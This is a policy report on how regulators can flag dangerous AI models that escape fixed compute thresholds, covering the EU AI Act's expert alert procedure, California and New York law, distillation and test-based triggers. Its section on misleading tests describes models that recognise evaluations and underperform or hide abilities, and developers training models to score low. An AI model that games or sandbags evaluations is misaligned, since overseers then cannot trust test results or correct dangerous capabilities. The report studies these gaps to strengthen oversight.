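# Expert-triggered escalation for dangerous AI models that fixed thresholds miss

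## What is expert-triggered escalation?

Expert-triggered escalation is a procedure that lets scientists require or ask a public authority to examine an AI model that no automatic rule has caught. It supplements fixed thresholds, the usual way of deciding which models deserve attention. A fixed threshold is set in advance and triggers duties when a model crosses it, without anyone having to judge that particular model. The clearest example of expert-triggered escalation is in the European Union, where a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Government testing bodies and company employees sometimes play a similar role.

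### Training compute and the thresholds now on the books

Most legal thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the early full statement of the case for such thresholds, gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs need more because the chips rarely work at their full rated speed.

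The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set a threshold in training compute. The source for the EU law is the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, from the Commission's online edition of the Act as consolidated in July 2026. The source for California is AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, and the source for New York is the amending bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

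| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force | Publish a transparency report at release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
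| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Not yet in force | Publish a transparency report at release, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

Both American laws place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A federal executive order of October 2023 used the same 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

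The AI Act puts some duties on the provider of every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It puts stricter duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm linked to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once it crosses the EU line. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but the stricter duties apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

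There is disagreement about which compute should count toward the total. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, and a recital of the EU act also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first and largest run. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and that developers repeat it so often that constant recounting would be a burden. That advice is now dated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts post-training's share of compute at about 20% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, updates the earlier paper and shares an author with it.

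AI companies draw lines of their own, in terms of what a model can do. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with published safety policies before the revisions of 2026. Such policies contain capability thresholds, points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards:

- In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Others concern novel weapons of the same kind, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.
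- OpenAI has two levels, which it sets out in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm; one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.
- Google DeepMind (2025) uses Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which, as the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains, start a proportionate assessment before a model gets as far as a critical level.

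These lines track the danger more closely than an operation count does, but someone has to decide whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to determine this. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. That summer, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In a notice on such capabilities, OpenAI said it had concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule them out. It has since rated the model Critical, and the UK AI Security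 Institute, a government testing body, backed that rating in December 2026 after its own tests.

Capability thresholds already depend partly on expert judgement, but AI companies choose both the experts and the thresholds. California's act requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and lets them decide what those thresholds are.

### Why lawmakers like fixed lines

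An operation count is easy to apply. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from records of hardware use, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. The count is also hard to manipulate. A developer could tune a model to score lower on a particular test while leaving its abilities mostly intact, but using less training compute with the same methods makes the model worse.

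The compute count is also available early. Companies plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. Tests for dangerous abilities can't give this warning because the model hasn't been trained yet. The expense of compute also keeps small firms below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff costs.

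California wrote these preferences into law. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a covered model. It must favour definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine before training starts whether the law will apply. A definition that depended on a scientific committee's opinion would do badly on all three counts. This is a fair objection to replacing thresholds with expert-triggered escalation, but a much weaker objection to adding escalation to them.

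Heim and Koessler propose compute as an "initial filter", not as a measure of danger. An easily checked threshold picks out models for a closer look, and evaluations then decide what safeguards each model needs. They call compute a very crude proxy because it tracks a model's training performance imperfectly, as performance does capabilities and capabilities do risk. Regulators in other fields also use initial filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment, and the Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

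This kind of filter does nothing about a model that falls below it. In their update for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues keep most of the 2024 case and still treat compute as the best proxy available before release, but they report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They also advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They can recommend a higher threshold because, they point out, it does not have to be perfect when the Commission can still classify a model below it as posing systemic risk. That is a reasonable argument, provided that somebody tells the Commission which models to look at.

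### Who may flag, on what evidence, and what must follow

Any scheme of expert-triggered escalation is defined by who may flag a model, what evidence they need, and what the authority must then do. Existing laws differ greatly on these points.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90*, the EU's scientific panel may send the AI Office a formal, reasoned warning, called a qualified alert, when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs among those with systemic risk. The model need not have crossed any threshold, and nothing need have gone wrong yet. California lets any member of the public report to its Office of Emergency Services, but only about critical safety incidents, such as deaths that follow the theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one. The act defines these incidents in terms of models trained with more than 10^26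 operations, so a scientist's concern about a smaller model does not qualify. The act encourages, but does not require, the developers it covers to report incidents involving smaller models.

Both laws allow the authority to act on a report from outside experts, but neither requires it to. California's office *shall* review incident reports from developers but *may* review those from the public. In the EU, the Commission *may* use its powers of investigation after an alert from the panel.

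The EU rules distinguish between alerts, designation and restriction. Experts raise an alert to tell the authority that a model deserves examination, which doesn't change the provider's duties. Through designation, the authority places a particular model or firm under stricter rules that didn't apply automatically. The Commission can designate a model after an alert or on its own initiative. The provider must then evaluate the model and manage its risks, like any provider whose model is above the fixed threshold, but it can keep offering the model. Only restriction limits access. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

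An alert only prompts a closer look at a model, so it can reasonably rest on much weaker evidence than an order to take the model off the market. Experts who believe that an alert amounts to a ban will hold back until they are nearly certain, and companies that believe this will fight every alert as if their product were at stake.

### False alarms and misses

Any trigger, whether a number in a statute or a committee of scientists, can go wrong in two ways.

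| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fires** | Correct catch | False alarm: the developer and the regulator spend time and money on needless scrutiny |
| **The trigger does not fire** | Miss: the model reaches users without the extra scrutiny | Correct pass |

With a single fixed threshold, reducing false alarms increases misses, and vice versa. Heim and Koessler describe a low compute threshold as potentially overinclusive and a high one as potentially underinclusive. Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, for example, would reduce false alarms but increase misses. California's legislature acknowledged the misses in its SB 53 findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require further legislation.

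Adding experts as a second trigger can catch dangerous models that the threshold misses, but it can also flag more safe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. If experts notice half of the missed dangerous models, the share missed falls to 10%. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the safe models that the threshold passed, the false alarm rate rises from 30% to 33.5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the experts can detect and how often their flags are wrong.

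It also depends on whether a false alarm or a miss is easier to correct. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, so the law offers a slow remedy for a false alarm. A miss may have no remedy, because a developer that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

Experts who review research on dangerous pathogens, or monitor medicines after they go on sale, have long flagged hazards that a fixed rule would overlook. Both fields have records of what reviewers caught, what they missed and how long the authorities took to respond, which AI oversight largely lacks. The comparison with AI is weakest on measuring and containing harm, because a drug has a measurable dose and a known patient, while a model can be copied without limit and used in ways its developer never hears about.

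## How can a dangerous model fall below a fixed threshold?

A compute threshold catches a dangerous model only if its dangerous abilities took a lot of training compute to create and the official count includes that compute. Neither is certain any more, because developers can train more efficiently, copy abilities from a larger model, or add them after training has ended. Thresholds based on tests avoid some of these problems but have others.

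### Efficient training

Two published figures are enough for a rough estimate of a language model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to predict the next token and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward the total.

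DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates from test scores that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, took more than eleven times as much compute.

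DeepSeek-V3 is now old, but its successors illustrate the same point. DeepSeek's technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), give figures for three of them.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
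| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, a September 2026 model that anyone can download, matches the closed frontier models on most benchmarks. It still trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which is somewhat reassuring because many would-be weapon makers lack that knowledge.

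Whether V4-Pro falls below the threshold can depend on which compute is counted. The estimate covers only pre-training, and 3% more compute would put the model over the threshold. Post-training made up about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's earlier R1, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold when post-training is included.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer gives the teacher many prompts, records its answers and trains the student to reproduce them. In a newer variant, the student writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards the probabilities the teacher would have given each word. DeepSeek used this variant for V4. It trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then had a single model learn from them all.

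In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) collected estimates of how much compute distillation saves. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In another set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about tenfold. This is best read as an upper limit, because they partly assume that a student model a tenth of its teacher's size needs a tenth of the compute, and a student that small doesn't always match its teacher.

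The EU's count includes the compute used to produce synthetic data, but that compute reflects very little of what a student model gains from its teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the EU threshold, however much compute went into training the teacher. The teacher may also belong to another company, and then the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher used.

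Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover every model distilled from one above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which in the EU would be 10^24 FLOP.

### Computation at run time, and tools

Users can also get better answers from a trained model by using more computation when it runs. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. None of this computation counts towards the training total.

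Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can improve performance about as much as using 100 times more training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where they continue much further. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments published between 2022 and 2024 and vary by task.

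Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the cost of each request may put developers off this approach. The cost would matter much less to an attacker who needs one working exploit and can afford it.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is at a quarter of the EU threshold, but according to *DeepSeek-V4*, it performs about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro when given its largest budget for thinking. It does worse than the larger DeepSeek-V4 model on the hardest tasks for agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves. It also does worse on tests of knowledge, since more time to think doesn't supply facts that the model never learned.

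Tools also add to what a model can do. A model that only writes text can describe an attack on a computer network. With access to a command line, it can try the attack, read the error message and try again. Other people can attach such tools to a downloadable model long after its release, when the developer has finished counting its training compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including extra computation at run time, though more initial training also continues to help.

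### Specialised models

A model can be dangerous in one field without being large. Epoch AI looked for biology, audio generation and game-playing models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and found no publicly disclosed examples.

The American executive order of 2023 dealt with this by setting a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, at 10^23 operations, one-thousandth of its general threshold. The order is no longer in force, and the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent.

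In the EU, even a lower threshold might not cover a specialized model. The stricter duties apply only to general-purpose models, and a model that does little besides design proteins may not count as one. The scientific panel's alerts are also limited to general-purpose models.

### Gaps in the count

Some of the gaps that Pistillo and Villalobos identified have since closed. They worried that the American executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, but all three current laws count it, at least in a recital. Model expansion remains a problem. A developer adds parameters to a trained model and trains the enlarged version, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. This saves 20% to 76% of the compute. At the upper end, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch takes about 7 × 10^24. The EU would probably add the compute from the two stages of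 training together, but it doesn't adjust for the compute saved.

Models that never leave the company are harder still to catch. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never launches it, and sells a distilled student model that falls below the threshold. Whether this works depends on how carefully authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models.

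A company can also use a model internally to write code or help with research for months before releasing it. A model can have dangerous abilities before release, as OpenAI found with Astra. California and New York require transparency reports only at release, although California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

Outsiders can only roughly check a developer's reported training compute. Epoch AI has a method for estimating compute from benchmark scores, but when it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Erben and colleagues note that there is also no standard way to measure training compute across different designs. They suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would also bring in many distilled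 and efficient models, because a regulator couldn't tell from the figures alone whether a developer had used compute efficiently or under-reported it.

### Tests that mislead

The capability thresholds in company safety policies avoid the problem of counting operations, but they depend on tests that can make a model look safer than it is.

A dangerous model can score below a fixed threshold if it recognises that it is being tested. It may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or fail to show an ability that it has, and so score as low as a model that lacks the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

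Testers can also underestimate a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores much better on reasoning when it is allowed to think for longer, so a tester who limited its thinking would have recorded lower scores. Poor tools can have the same effect. A model may do badly on a hacking test only because the tester gave it a clumsy way to edit files.

Developers may have reasons to prefer a low score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, consider two ways to get one: training the model to do badly on a particular test, or testing it half-heartedly. They expect reputation to discourage both, because customers see a low score as a sign of a poor product. That is plausible for mathematics or programming, but much less so for knowledge of biological weapons, because few customers want it.

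Tests may also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule that required safeguards only after a clear positive result would have allowed the companies to release the same models without them.

### Old models above the line

The EU threshold also catches models that no longer deserve much attention. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it believes took less, though it can't confidently rule out that they reached the threshold. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. The list includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023. GPT-4 took nearly five times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is far more capable but falls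 below the threshold.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will keep growing, reaching between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

This is the main reason Erben and colleagues want to raise the threshold to 10^26. Doing so would shorten the list, since of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. But the list would soon grow again. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 17 months.

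Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training runs, for instance by setting it at a tenth of their compute. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today.

Two reasons to raise the threshold are that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed alarming and that a regulator has only so many staff. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, and Pistillo and Villalobos would do so for models built with compute-saving techniques. Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to study new abilities as they first appear should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If it wants to find every model with a given dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as that ability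 takes less compute to produce, and will have many more models to examine.

### A score built from tests

Two other studies for the Joint Research Centre propose automatic triggers based on what a model does. Hobbhahn and colleagues would combine several benchmark results into a single capability score using principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combinations of measurements that best account for the differences between cases. This technique suits language models because those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In research the study builds on, three such combinations accounted for 97% of the variation between models.

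The method has four steps:

1. Collect the results of many models on the same benchmarks. The worked example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).
2. Rescale the results so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.
3. Find the combination that explains the most variation, which the study interprets as general capability, and use its weights to score each model.
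4. Choose a reference model. Its score becomes the threshold.

In the example, each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight, 3.27, followed by MMLU-Pro at 2.60, MATH-level-5 at 2.30 and HumanEval at 1.98. The score is the sum of the weighted results minus 5.25.

GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scores 0.99. A model that scored the same on all four benchmarks would reach the threshold at about 61.5% on each. Developers would save money by running the cheap tests first, and a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The regulator would update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, because models soon score too close to full marks for a benchmark to distinguish them.

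Such a score would catch efficient and distilled models because it measures abilities regardless of how a model got them, but it would do badly with specialised models. A biology model might score too low on the general knowledge test to be examined further, and Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves say that coding benchmarks are not useful for assessing biological capabilities.

Updating the threshold creates another gap. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the required score rises as those models improve. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would be just as dangerous after the update, but it might fall below the new threshold.

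### A second trigger for specific dangers

Vanschoren (2025) observes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. He proposes a dual trigger that adds safety benchmarks to the capability score. The benchmarks test directly for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

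Running every safety test on every model would be expensive, so Vanschoren divides testing into two tiers. All models would take a cheap test of general capability and some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only those that scored high enough, showed a warning sign or were meant for a high-risk field would go on to the detailed tests.

This saving brings back part of the problem. A model with modest general ability that is unusually good at hacking could pass the first tier, because the quick checks don't cover hacking. To catch it, someone would have to know in advance that it belonged in a high-risk field.

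Vanschoren says that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and that fixed tests may miss unforeseen dangers, so human experts must also probe the models. False alarms could also be common. Many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark of how well models resist hazardous requests, so a strict pass mark would flag many of them.

The three triggers have different blind spots:

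| How a model might escape | Compute threshold | Capability score | Dual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training or distillation | Can miss it | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it |
| Run-time computation and added tools | Misses it | Catches it only if the tests include them | Catches it only if the tests include them |
| Narrow training, as in biology | Misses it | Likely to miss it | Catches it if someone has marked the field as high-risk |
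| Use inside the company only | Catches it if the developer reports a large enough run | Misses it unless someone tests the model | Misses it unless someone tests the model |
| Poor performance during tests | Unaffected | Can miss it | Can miss it |

Both proposals would still require judgement, and both studies recommend that a multi-disciplinary expert group help choose the tests and keep them up to date.

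### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They proposed compute only as a first filter, followed by other checks, so dangerous models that fall below the threshold don't refute their position.

Their more substantial argument is that new general abilities should appear first in models that the regulator is already watching, and in cheaper models only after a delay. Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of cheaper ones, which keeps the leading models above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that models anyone can download trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A regulator that had studied the leading models would have about half a year to prepare.

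The argument works well for general-purpose models that trail the leading ones. It is weaker for a biology model, which may develop an ability that no larger model has shown. Even among the trailing models, someone still has to find out which have caught up, and they can't do that from compute figures.

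## How does the EU's scientific panel issue an alert?

Members of the panel draft an alert, at least 31 of the 60 members must back it, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. Article 90 of the AI Act gives the panel this power, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. The panel has existed only since June 2026 and no alert from it is public, so there is very little practice to examine.

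### The two grounds

Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel and lists its tasks. The main ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), include sending alerts, helping to develop methods for evaluating models, and advising on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. The experts can also help national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale in each country.

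Article 90, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, gives two grounds for an alert: that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk.

The first ground suits a model of middling ability with one dangerous skill. If a small model turned out to be unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, and people in several EU countries were using it, the panel could send an alert about that risk without claiming that the model was among the most capable.

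The second ground suits efficient and distilled models. A model can meet the Article 51 conditions by having high-impact capabilities, even if its training compute was below the threshold. It can also meet them if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, training data size and number of registered users. The panel might use this ground for a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which rivals leading closed models but falls below the compute threshold. The panel would have to argue that the model was comparable with the most advanced ones, but it wouldn't have to identify a particular harm.

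Both grounds apply to a specific model, so an alert is poorly suited to raising concerns about the whole industry, such as weak security at several companies.

An alert must name a point of contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. It must also include any other information the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. Article 90 doesn't prescribe a test, a score or a form of proof. It describes the contact as belonging to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", as if the Commission had already classified the model. That is probably careless drafting, because the second ground would have little use if the panel could apply it only to models already in that class.

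### Preparing an alert

Panel members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative, and the regulation doesn't require a minimum number of members to do so. They don't need the AI Office's permission, although the Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

Some evidence is easy to get if a developer has published a model's parameters, because panel members can download the model and test it themselves, or use tests that other researchers have run. They may need help to get evidence about a closed model.

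One option is a public hearing. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise it. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the secretariat. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing works better for gathering views on a general problem than for investigating a weakness that attackers could exploit.

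The other option is to ask for company documents. The panel can't demand these directly from a provider. It has to go through five steps:

1. The panel needs a rapporteur, a member with responsibility for the task.
2. At least a third of the members, 20 out of 60, must authorise the rapporteur to make the request.
3. The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the task from being done, and that the request goes no further than the task requires.
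4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends the request to the provider.

Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task may read what comes back.

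Appointing a rapporteur could be an obstacle when panel members start an alert themselves. One article of the regulation lets the Commission appoint rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, and another refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. Neither provides for members to choose their own, so they may need the cooperation of the Commission, the body they intend to alert, before they can request any documents.

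The third step is also awkward, because an alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk. The AI Office can tell members who already have one that they don't need the documents to issue the alert, while members without one will struggle to explain why they need documents about that particular model. A sensible AI Office would accept that documents can turn a vague suspicion into a well-reasoned alert, but the wording would also support a refusal.

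The AI Office can spend two weeks on a request for company documents and another two weeks on the alert that follows. An alert based on those documents could therefore take four weeks of official processing, plus the time the provider takes to answer and the panel takes to draft and vote.

### Thirty-one votes

An alert needs the support of "at least a simple majority of the members" of the panel. This means a majority of all members, including those who don't vote, so abstaining or not answering has the same effect as voting against. When all 60 seats are filled, an alert needs 31 votes.

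If only 40 members vote, an alert needs support from 31 of them, or 78%. An ordinary vote would need only a majority of the votes cast, which is 21. If fewer than 31 members vote, the alert fails even if all of them support it. Members who stay out of a vote because of a conflict of interest also make it harder to reach 31, since the regulation doesn't remove them from the total.

The panel's rules of procedure could change this arithmetic. The regulation requires those rules to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". Under such a procedure, members receive a proposal with a deadline, and those who don't reply by then count as consenting. In the strictest form, a single objection stops the proposal, which then usually goes to a discussion or a vote. In a looser form, silent members would count as voting in favour. The table compares the looser form with a vote in which members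 must actively support the alert.

| Members who reply | Votes in favour needed, if silence doesn't count | Votes in favour needed, if silence counts as consent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 (52% of replies) | 31 (52%) |
| 50 | 31 (62%) | 21 (42%) |
| 40 | 31 (78%) | 11 (28%) |
| 30 | Cannot pass | 1 (3%) |

The last column describes a possible rule, but it is doubtful whether the panel could adopt it for alerts. The regulation allows the panel to add "more specific procedures" for issuing alerts, but it still requires a decision by a majority of members. Someone would have to argue that 19 explicit supporters and 12 members who did not respond amount to such a decision, and a provider challenging an alert would dispute that.

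Nobody outside the panel can tell which version applies. The regulation requires publication of the panel's rules of procedure, but the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't have them. The panel may not have adopted any yet. The Act's other two advisory bodies do have rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society among others, adopted its rules on 16 November, and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed new ones two days later.

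The panel adopts its rules by a majority of its members, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office is half of the secretariat, so it has a say in how easily the panel can send it alerts.

The Commission justified the majority requirement by citing the possible consequences of an alert for the provider. This concern is reasonable if an alert leaks, since it could damage the company's reputation before anyone had checked the claim. But an alert by itself has no legal effect on the provider, and the requirement makes it harder for specialists to raise an alert about a danger in their own field. The panel includes specialists in cyberattacks, risk assessment, the measurement of compute and several other fields. If a few biologists on the panel noticed that a model gave dangerously good advice about viruses, they would need to persuade more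 than two dozen colleagues, most of whom couldn't judge the evidence.

A smaller group has other options. Members can raise a concern at a meeting, or the panel can give the AI Office ordinary advice on how to classify a model. The regulation sets no special majority for this advice and leaves the procedure to the panel's rules. These routes are quicker, but they don't require the AI Office to reach a decision within two weeks.

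### Two weeks at the AI Office

The panel sends the alert through a secure online interface, where it can also correct, change or withdraw the alert. The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to use the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which range from requesting information to restricting a model. It has no deadline for finishing an investigation.

The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete. At any time before it decides, the AI Office may ask for more information, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the information arrives. Read literally, this restarts the two weeks instead of pausing them. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the AI Office asks a question on 12 March, and the panel answers on 2 April. The new deadline is 16 April, more than six weeks after the panel sent the alert. The regulation doesn't limit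 how many times the AI Office may ask for more information.

The regulation also doesn't make clear who should answer. It refers to "the requesting member", although an alert comes from the panel as a whole. The drafters may have copied the phrase from the rule on document requests, where it makes sense because a rapporteur sends those. If all 60 members had to approve a substantial answer, the delay would grow.

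If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two other panel members to advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The regulation doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This looks deliberate, or at least like a conspicuous gap, because the same regulation requires reasons for two less important decisions: refusing the panel's request for documents, and refusing to let a national authority use the panel's help. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on document requests and its decisions on them. For alerts, the Act requires it to tell the Board about the measures it takes, so the Board might never hear of an alert that led to no measures.

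A panel member who wanted an explanation could cite the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. That may not help, because the Charter describes receiving reasons as a right of the people affected by a decision, and the panel is an advisory body.

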